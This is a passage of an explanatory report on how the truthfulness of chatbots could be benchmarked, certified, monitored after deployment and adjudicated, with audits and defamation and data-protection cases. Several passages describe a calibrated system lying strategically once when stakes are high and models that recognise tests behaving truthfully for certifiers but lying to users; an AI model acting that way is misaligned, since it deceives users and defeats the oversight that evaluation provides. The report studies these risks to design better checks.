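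A calibrated system can still lie. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns a probability of 90 percent to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. Nine out of ten are true, so its calibration is perfect. Listeners end up slightly too doubtful about the nine true statements and badly wrong about the false one, which the system can choose to suit its purposes. In a larger test, a single lie would not stand out from the ordinary errors. Out of 1,000 statements rated at 90 percent, the number of true ones can easily land 19 above or below the expected 900 by chance alone. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who is extremely truthful in order to win trust, and then lies once when the stakes are high. To catch such a lie, the certifier has to judge that statement individually.

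### Factuality benchmarks and the value of declining

Two older benchmarks influenced the current ones. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, with answers graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Several newer benchmarks use harder questions but keep SimpleQA's basic format.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four tests built at Google. Models answer questions about images, answer factual questions from memory, answer questions using web search, and write long answers based only on a document. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of 68.8 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (62.1 percent) and GPT-5 (61.8 percent). All three have since had successors. The memory test, which has 2,104 questions, is the most useful guide to how models behave when they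 don't know an answer. The share of wrong answers in the table below is 100 percent minus the other two columns, so it may include a few answers that the automated judge couldn't classify.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 1% |
| o3 | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% |

The main score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and Cheng and colleagues note that guessing is the best way to raise it. OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, although it gave about a third more wrong answers. GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong answers of the 15 models tested because it declined two-thirds of the questions. A certifier that counted only wrong answers would therefore rank it first, even though its accuracy was the second-lowest.

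Google built the ranking, and its own Gemini models took the top two places. A Gemini model also graded the answers to the memory test. Cheng and colleagues checked these grades against a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the rankings stayed the same. Some design choices may even have hurt Gemini, since the web search test excludes questions that a Gemini model had answered correctly without searching. Still, a certifier would need to be more independent of the companies whose systems it tests.

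The company Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, has a benchmark that penalises wrong answers directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. An AI system wrote them from authoritative sources. The instructions tell each model that it is better to decline than to answer wrongly. Partly correct answers and refusals earn nothing, and the score is

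100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the rest, or 49 percent of all questions. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gave it a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth.

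Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026 the best score Artificial Analysis reported was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and in September GPT-6 Astra led its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 44. In October the company switched to a 3,000-question version of the test that leaves out many questions that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

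Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and it answered 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Gemini's published figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and about 5 percent wrong. A buyer who wants the most knowledgeable model would choose Fable, but it gave wrong answers more than four times as often as Gemini.

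The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). AA-Omniscience uses a *k* of 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. That seems lax for a truthfulness certificate. To discourage answers from a model that is less than 90 percent sure, the certifier would have to set the penalty at 9 points.

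A heavy penalty for false answers makes it attractive to say very little. Two models tested for *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave the right answer equally often, but Llama answered 30 percent of the questions falsely and Gemma 59 percent, because Llama declined more. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that declines should tell users where to find reliable information. For example, a voting chatbot that declines to give a deadline could link to the state's calendar. A certifier could give credit for this, or require a minimum share of helpful answers alongside a maximum rate of falsehoods.

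### From the test to real use

Benchmarks mostly avoid the questions whose answers political interests would want to influence. For the FACTS memory test, annotators had to reject an answer if online sources disagreed about it. The web search test leaves out questions whose answers are likely to change within five years. These rules make grading more reliable, but they exclude questions about the effects of a minimum wage and about Pennsylvania's current ballot deadline, which changes with each election. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's political answers are accurate.

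Error rates on a benchmark don't show how often a model will be wrong in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues kept only memory questions that five other models had all failed to answer correctly, so Gemini 3 Pro's 22 percent error rate is probably much higher than its rate on everyday questions. But real users ask vague or leading questions, which a benchmark of short, precise ones doesn't cover. Accuracy also depends on the tools a model can use. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 31 percent of questions correctly from memory and 73 percent with web search, although the two tests used different questions.

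Evans and colleagues expect realistic testing to be feasible for narrow tasks such as customer service, and much harder for general chatbots. When a developer makes only a minor update, the certifier could reuse conversations people had with the previous version.

Public questions can also leak into developers' training data, and a model may then memorize the answers. Both FACTS and AA-Omniscience therefore keep some questions private. When the new version of AA-Omniscience came out, 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The new version omits the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis had published earlier, so this result doesn't show that leaks are harmless. But it provides a baseline, and if models later do better on the public questions, leakage is a likely reason. Private questions can leak too, because the certifier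 has to send them to the developer's servers unless it runs the system on its own machines.

Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Evans and colleagues warned that if automated testers behave differently from people, a system could be truthful during certification and lie to real users. More questions of the same kind wouldn't expose such a system, since it could answer them all truthfully.

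## Testing systems that are already in use

An evaluator testing a system that is already in use has to check whether the system's answers are true and whether the system has changed since it was certified.

Outsiders can't currently tell with any reliability whether a system has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven of them published safety test results with figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one in the results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases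 in 19 months, so a certificate for "deepseek-chat" would soon have been out of date.

### Proving which model is running

A computer can reduce a model's files to a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one number in the files. A certifier could publish the hash of the model it tested. It is harder to show that the model on a company's servers has the same hash, because the company controls the servers and could report any hash it liked.

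Remote attestation gets around this by using a sealed area inside the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The company loads a model into this area, and the chip computes the model's hash and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. The user's device then compares the signed hash with the hash the certifier published. Swapping the model would change the hash, and the company can't forge the chip's signature without the key.

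In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this slows a system down. With the protection on, a small Llama model running on an Nvidia chip produced about 15 percent less text per second when handling one request, but only 3 percent less when handling 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs. They think the main obstacle is adoption. Companies would need suitable hardware and would have to open enough of their software for outsiders to know what the hash covers. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

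A less expensive method is for the company to attach a cryptographic signature to each answer, so that anyone can verify that the answer came from that company. If Google had signed Gemini's answer about the Pennsylvania ballot deadline, a voter could have proved later that it came from Google. But the signature doesn't identify the model, so it wouldn't reveal whether the company had swapped in a different one.

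Spot audits, in which an inspector compares the running model's hash with the certified model's, rely on deterrence. Suppose running a cheaper model saves the company $1 million a year and an inspector has a one in ten chance of catching it that year. Cheating is then profitable on average unless losing the certificate would cost the company more than $10 million. A small developer might take the risk if few of its customers care about certificates.

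Inspections would be simple if companies stored their models the way the hosting service Replicate does, identifying each version by its hash and keeping old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company that does this, but Replicate's example suggests the obstacle isn't technical.

### Comparing answers with a reference

An auditor who gets no help from the company can still compare the text that its system produces with text from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor gives the same prompts to the company's system and to the trusted copy, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The test then measures how similar pairs of answers are, by counting the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment, and calculates

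difference = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the company's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the same model match at 30 percent of positions on average. If the company is running the right model, answers from different sets also match at 30 percent, and the difference is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If answers from different sets match at only 25 percent, the difference is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.1. To see whether that could be chance, a computer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often a random split produces a difference at least as large.

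In simulations, the test typically caught an altered model 77 percent of the time. The alterations included quantization, which saves money by storing the model's numbers less precisely, and adding a hidden watermark to the model's text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering models from Meta's Llama family in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of the models Meta had released, and some differed as much as a completely different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no company saw the results before publication, but a certifier would need to avoid such ties altogether.

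A company can cheat the test in several ways. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the system which model it is doesn't help, because the operator can instruct it to give a false name.

Later tests are designed to detect partial swaps. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the company. It compares that answer with many from a trusted copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), and ranks it among them by how likely the trusted model was to write it. If the models are the same, the company's answer is equally likely to have any rank.

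This works less well when honest companies run the same model with different settings. One may use a higher "temperature", which makes answers more varied, and another may discourage repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely for the advertised model. A few such answers suggest that another model handled some of the requests, because a change of settings would shift all the answers together.

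With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, API-TAIL wrongly flagged honest services at most 7 percent of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The two older tests, adapted to the same conditions, detected none of the swaps they were tried on. But API-TAIL failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. This is worrying because an older release is a natural choice for a company that wants to save money quietly. The company behind API-TAIL also designed the comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful.

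All these tests need a trusted reference, which is easy to get only for open-weight models, the ones anyone can download. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has a copy of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. For these models, Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same service as the reference. A certifier could save a few thousand answers at certification and compare new ones with them every month.

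Such comparisons would probably find many changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked two of the hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, about the suspected changes to their services. Both declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many companies don't release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two continuations, so that even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it chooses. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

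None of these tests can show whether a change made the system less truthful. An update might correct the Pennsylvania deadline or introduce a new error, and the tests would detect a change either way. A detected change is therefore a reason to test the system again, not to withdraw its certificate. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to re-evaluate a model when its abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount, and to disclose any change to its instructions, filters or search tools.

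### When the answers change but the model doesn't

The US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website on 29 September 2026. Asked that day whether there had been widespread voter fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. The answer contradicted President Trump, and Democratic politicians widely shared answers like it. When asked the same question the next day, the chatbot said that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

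AFP said it was unclear whether officials had intervened. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. The new answer reads like a rule somebody wrote, so a change of instructions is plausible. But chatbots often answer the same question differently by chance, and on 30 September this one still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

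The second answer about fraud wasn't false, so a test that only counts falsehoods would have missed the change. Hashes might not have revealed it either, because if officials did change the instructions, the model itself could have stayed the same. An attestation scheme would have to cover the instructions as well as the model, and many operators would object because they treat their instructions as trade secrets.

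Elon Musk's company xAI has twice attributed unusual answers from its chatbot, Grok, to changes outside the model. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions. In July it instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, in what Metaxa and Engler call the "infamous MechaHitler incident". xAI blamed an update to the code around the model rather than the model itself. Publishing the instructions makes changes to them easier to trace, provided that the published version is the one in use.

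Web search can change a chatbot's answers even if the company does nothing. The Alaska Independent looks like a local newspaper but is run by American Independent Media, a progressive media group. Its website was registered on 30 May 2026, ahead of a close Senate race in Alaska, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). By the summer, a chatbot tested in April could be using this site as a source, even though it didn't exist at the time of the test.

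Answers also depend on how people access the model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface for programmers doesn't have. The consumer group Which? found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, behave differently from its Gemini chatbot. Chatbots may remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user, whereas auditors usually work with new accounts.

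Metaxa and Engler conclude that researchers should ask chatbots the same questions every day or week and keep the answers, because occasional audits aren't enough. Their system, AI Watchman, recorded a possible jump in GPT-4.1's refusals to answer questions about Israel in August 2025. A month later, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion pills, GPT-5 began to refuse more questions about abortion, then returned to normal within about a week. Probably nobody would have noticed this without the weekly record, though Metaxa and Engler say it doesn't prove the company intervened.

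They estimate that a monitor should repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. If a chatbot gives the wrong ballot deadline one time in five, an auditor who asks once will miss the error 80 percent of the time, and one who asks 20 times will miss it about 1 percent of the time. Asking four chatbots 200 questions 20 times each produces 16,000 answers, which a weekly monitor has to pay for every week.

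### Who audits the chatbots, and how

In the largest recent audit, published in May 2026, Forum AI put 3,136 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The questions covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and everyday consumer matters. About 30 percent of the answers contained at least one factual error. Grok had the highest rate, at 43 percent, just above Claude. Many of the errors were in small, specific details. For instance, Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average increase was about 22 percent.

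Forum AI's much higher figure got the most attention. It said that 90 percent of answers about elections were flawed, but it counted an answer as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned towards one side or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. An accurate answer could therefore fail because of one link to a state-controlled Chinese newspaper, which matters but is a different problem from falsehood. Nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

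Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta. She says that AI companies are "grading their own homework" and that outsiders need to do the grading. Her company is a start-up that graded the answers with its own AI system, so a study that finds serious problems also advertises its technology. Anthropic replied that it would welcome reviewing the underlying data, and that it trains Claude to treat opposing views even-handedly. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment. Anthropic's request seems reasonable, because a developer can't correct or dispute an error rate without seeing the answers behind it.

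In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and had their own journalists review more than 3,000 answers. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20 percent. The higher figure includes faults such as poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact. Public broadcasters know the news well, but they compete with chatbots for audiences, and the study looked in particular at how chatbots treated broadcasters' own content. In an earlier BBC study, which gave four chatbots access to BBC articles, 19 percent of the answers introduced factual errors, according to Metaxa and Engler.

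Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that asks the public for donations, repeatedly asked a much smaller set of questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its AI Trust Benchmark, staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

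Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and never repeated the central false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found inconsistencies that an audit could easily have missed if it had asked each question only once. However, 22 questions can't cover much of what people ask. Full Fact publishes the questions with its model answers, which lets outsiders check its work but also means a developer could fix those 22 answers without changing anything else.

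The non-profit Just Facts took the opposite approach and wrote questions to tempt chatbots into error. It gave the paid versions of four chatbots 100 questions, each based on a falsehood that it associated with either the left or the right. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, citing Fox News, reports these scores:

| Chatbot | Correct when tempted with right-wing falsehoods | Correct when tempted with left-wing falsehoods |
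|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Just Facts also decided what counted as false, and some of its decisions look doubtful. All four chatbots said that the US violent crime rate in 2023 was near its lowest level in 50 years. Just Facts marked this as a left-wing falsehood because government figures showed a 37 percent rise between 2020 and 2023. That rise doesn't refute the claim, because a rate can rise 37 percent from a very low level and still be low by the standards of the past 50 years. If there were about 50 questions on each side, each disputed ruling would move a chatbot's score by about two points. An auditor with a political aim could produce almost any gap by choosing the falsehoods carefully.

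Just Facts' findings about sources are easier to verify and more alarming. The chatbots cited 419 sources in 400 answers, and 104 of those sources were web pages that didn't exist. Another 77 didn't support the statement they were attached to. An outsider can confirm that a page is missing by trying to open it, whatever Just Facts' politics are.

NewsGuard's September 2026 audit, which its analysts published in *POLITICO*, tested whether seven chatbots would cite websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. It did not test whether the chatbots' answers were true. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. According to Novaknown, 48 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 71 percent of its answers, and Grok least often,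 in 29 percent.

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so ChatGPT's true rate on such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 85 percent. The rates are likely to be higher than they would be for ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard built the prompts around these sites. Left-leaning sites appeared about three times as often as right-leaning ones, but NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more in that period. NewsGuard also profits if people worry about where chatbots get their information, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This doesn't make the count wrong, and other researchers could repeat it cheaply.

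NewsGuard regularly audits whether leading AI models repeat false news claims. In late 2025, ten models did so 35 percent of the time. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company reports only the combined result because the problem affects the whole industry, and singling out the worst performer would distract from that. This policy has a serious drawback, since users can't use the results to choose a better chatbot and no developer has to answer for its own score. NewsGuard did name the chatbots in the election audit.

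These audits all rely mainly on written questions, so they provide little evidence of how chatbots handle pictures and video. Full Fact separately found that Grok had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

### Why the failure rates can't be compared

The table lists some of the headline rates with what each one counts.

| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
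|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | News and everyday subjects | A factual error | About 30% |
| Forum AI | Elections | An error, a political lean or a state-controlled source | 90% |
| EBU and BBC | News | Any significant problem | 45% |
| NewsGuard, regular audit | False news claims | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, election audit | Elections, built around 12 partisan sites | Citing a partisan site | 48% |
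| Just Facts | Political falsehoods | A wrong answer | 6% to 27%, depending on the chatbot and the side |

The choice of questions alone can produce large differences in reported error rates. Suppose a chatbot gets 5 percent of ordinary questions wrong and 40 percent of questions designed to mislead it. An audit in which a tenth of the questions are misleading will report an error rate of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 percent. An audit with only misleading questions will report 40 percent. Both figures would be correct, but neither shows how often the chatbot misleads real users unless the auditor knows what those users ask.

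Even the ranking of the chatbots changes between audits. Claude made factual errors more than four times as often as ChatGPT in Forum AI's study, but in Just Facts' study it did slightly worse than ChatGPT on right-wing falsehoods and better on left-wing ones. The two groups used different questions and graders, and they may have tested different versions of the chatbots. Readers can't tell from the published rates which of these differences explains the change.

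Refusals and partly correct answers also make accuracy harder to score. *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a Reuters Institute study of the 2024 UK election, found that ChatGPT-4o answered correctly 78 percent of the time. The other 22 percent of answers were either false or partly correct, so they can't all be counted as falsehoods. Gemini often declined to answer, so its rating would depend heavily on how the auditor counted refusals. The institute warns that different ways of judging accuracy give different results.

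### What a shared protocol would need

Auditors could make their results comparable without asking identical questions. They would first have to report factual errors, refusals, political lean and poor sources separately, and say how serious the errors were. Forum AI's 90 percent figure would then always appear with the 36 percent figure.

They would also need a way to separate differences between graders from differences between chatbots. Every auditor could grade the same few hundred answers along with its own. If one auditor found errors in 30 percent of these shared answers and another in 10 percent, the gap would have to come from the grading. Readers could then allow for that difference in grading when comparing the two auditors' other results.

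Auditors could use a shared core of questions drawn from what people really ask, which would show how chatbots perform in ordinary use. They could add misleading questions but report the results on those separately. As with benchmarks, auditors would have to keep some questions private and replace them regularly. The questions should also be politically balanced, and an auditor could let people from several parties propose some of them.

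Auditors should save every answer and record the product, the date, the user's location and language, and whether web search was on. These records would help settle disputes over test conditions, like the one between Anthropic and IFPG. Auditors should also send developers the answers before publication, give them time to point out mistakes, and publish the developers' replies.

Auditors also need legal protection. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms of service that ban benchmarking or contain broader clauses they could use against it. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking, though it earned the highest percentage of the points available to it for transparency about updates. Metaxa and Engler want laws that protect auditing in the public interest. So do Abraham and Bucknall, who suggest that protection could depend on open methods,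 notice to the company and non-commercial intent. The last condition would probably exclude Forum AI and NewsGuard, two of the most active auditors, unless lawmakers wrote an exception for companies that publish their questions and answers in full.

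## Ruling on complaints about single statements

Nobody yet seems to rule on complaints about the truthfulness of what AI systems tell users. Evans and colleagues sketch how a body that did so could work, and courts and data-protection regulators already handle some similar complaints.

### One complaint from report to reversal

Suppose a local newspaper's chatbot tells a reader that burglaries in her city rose by a fifth last year. She has read that they fell, so she reports the answer. The adjudicator receives the answer with the rest of the conversation, the newspaper's instructions to the chatbot and any web pages the chatbot consulted. This context can change the verdict, because if the reader had asked about the city centre a few messages earlier, the answer may have been about the centre and not the whole city.

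Software makes a cheap first check. It finds police figures showing a 3 percent fall, but also a note that the police changed how they count burglaries halfway through the year. It estimates a 70 percent chance that a full investigation would find against the chatbot. That is too uncertain for a verdict, so the complaint goes to a panel of specialists.

Evans and colleagues want the system and the people behind it to be able to present evidence. In this case, the developer's records show that the chatbot took its figure from a residents' blog. The panel decides that the statement was too likely to be false. It also finds the statement negligent, because other AI systems relied on the police figures. It imposes a fine and publishes its reasons, with as much of the exchange as it can. The developer may appeal.

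A year later the police recount the burglaries by the old method and find a rise of 19 percent. Evans and colleagues would mark many rulings as provisional and keep re-examining them even if nobody complained again, because a bad precedent could stop chatbots from repeating a true claim. If a ruling was overturned, the adjudicator would also refund the fine where possible. Later evidence can only help the developer in this scheme, because negligence depends on the evidence available to the system at the time.

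### Cheap checks that predict an expensive one

A panel can't investigate every complaint, so Evans and colleagues propose several tiers of review. Suppose 10,000 complaints arrive each month. Software settles the 9,000 it can classify with near certainty, trained reviewers settle another 950, and the panel takes the last 50. With so few cases, the panel can consult experts or give a jury of randomly chosen citizens time to learn about the subject, and it can explain its decisions at length.

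The lower tiers try to predict what the panel would decide. If people trust the panel and can see that the predictions are accurate, they have good reason to trust the 9,950 verdicts reached without it.

Somebody still has to test those predictions on ordinary cases. Evans and colleagues would escalate a complaint when the prediction is very uncertain, or perhaps when someone such as the operator will pay for a full investigation. Neither rule reliably catches wrong predictions made with high confidence, so the panel would also need to re-examine a random sample of settled complaints. If it checked 300 and agreed with every verdict, the adjudicator could say with 95 percent confidence that the panel would overturn fewer than about 1 percent of all settled complaints. At 50 cases a month, that sample alone would occupy the panel for six months.

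Letting people pay for escalation also favors operators. An operator facing a large fine will often pay, while a user whose complaint failed rarely will. The panel would then correct verdicts that were too harsh but leave most of those that were too lenient in place.

Tiers don't help if the panel is unpredictable. NewsBench's specialists agreed only weakly about which claims were true, and if a second panel would often overrule the first, the software has no stable verdict to predict. Evans and colleagues suggest that the cheapest checks could be publicly available. Outsiders could then inspect them, but a developer could also train its chatbot to produce falsehoods that pass. And if the panel is biased, software that predicts its verdicts accurately will spread that bias to thousands more. Evans and colleagues present their ideas as a starting point and acknowledge that practical experience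 may invalidate some of them.

### Who answers for a falsehood

The developer is responsible if the newspaper's chatbot invented the burglary figure, and the newspaper is responsible if it instructed the chatbot to play up crime. They could also agree in advance how to share responsibility. If the police had published a wrong figure, Evans and colleagues would penalise neither the developer nor the newspaper, because it was reasonable for the chatbot to rely on the police. This excuse doesn't apply if the source deserved no trust, like the residents' blog, or if the developer or newspaper supplied the false information. If the source was another AI system, that system may have committed the negligent falsehood.

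The adjudicator therefore has to decide which sources deserve trust, which can be as political as deciding the facts. A campaign could set up a website that looks like a local newspaper, let its chatbot quote the site, and then blame the site for any falsehood. To reject that excuse, the adjudicator would have to rule that a news outlet is unreliable.

Evans and colleagues want sanctions to rise steeply with the severity of a falsehood. Well-informed people tend to agree about severe falsehoods, which probably cause much of the harm, and a system can avoid them by declining to answer or admitting doubt. A steep scale also makes the adjudicator's mistakes in borderline cases less harmful. Suppose the fine for a flat falsehood, with an accuracy score of 0, is $10,000. The table compares a fine proportional to (1 − accuracy) with one proportional to (1 − accuracy)⁴.

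| Accuracy score | Proportional fine | Steep fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $4,000 | $256 |
| 0.4 | $6,000 | $1,296 |
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If the panel gives a statement a score of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.6, the developer overpays by $2,000 on the proportional scale and by about $1,000 on the steep one.

### Defamation suits

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist disproved the claim within about an hour and a half and never published it. The court did not decide the case until May 2025, when it ruled against Walters.

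Judge Tracie Cason held that a reader who knew ChatGPT made things up and had seen its warnings could not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make errors. Cason replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company was, and that Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. Under the 2021 proposal, the adjudicator itself would investigate that question by comparing ChatGPT with other systems, and it wouldn't matter whether the journalist had believed the answer.

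The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry's standard of care, and will therefore probably always meet it. He counts at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side, which is a lot of legal work over a falsehood that Walters conceded had caused him no actual damages.

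Public figures in the United States also have to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They must show that the people in the company who were responsible for the statement had this state of mind, which is difficult when no person wrote it. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is trying to do this by showing that he warned Google. He is suing over 22 statements that its AI products produced after he wrote to its legal department, including false accusations of sexual assault. He wants more than $15 million, Bloomberg Law reports. He earlier brought a similar suit against Meta but dropped it, according to Claims Journal (2026).

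In July 2026 the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage she had to decide only whether Starbuck's claims were possible, not probable, so her decision is little indication of who will win. For example, she accepted for now that Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. That number came from the AI itself, which Starbuck otherwise accuses of constantly making things up. To win, he will need clear and convincing evidence of malice.

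Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a more concrete claim of harm than most victims of falsehoods can make. It says Google's AI falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after finding such claims through Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that the company puts its losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts.

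A German court moved faster when Google's AI Overviews wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams. The Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against the claims, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). One of the false answers appeared on 10 February 2026, after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first*. The ruling came less than five months later. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed, treating the overview as a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. Google has to pay 80 percent of the legal costs and plans to appeal, Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reports.

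OpenAI's warnings to users helped its defense in Georgia, but Google did not benefit in Munich from arguing that users know to be careful. The difference matters a lot because if a general disclaimer is enough to defeat a defamation claim, developers can protect themselves without making their chatbots more truthful.

### Data-protection complaints

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. A complainant must show that the data concern them and are wrong, but doesn't have to show malice or damage to their reputation. In 2024 Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, complained that ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for him. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that OpenAI had told him it couldn't prevent this. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports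 that the company said it could only block certain prompts. A wrong birthday would hardly support a defamation suit, so data-protection law covers some falsehoods that defamation law doesn't.

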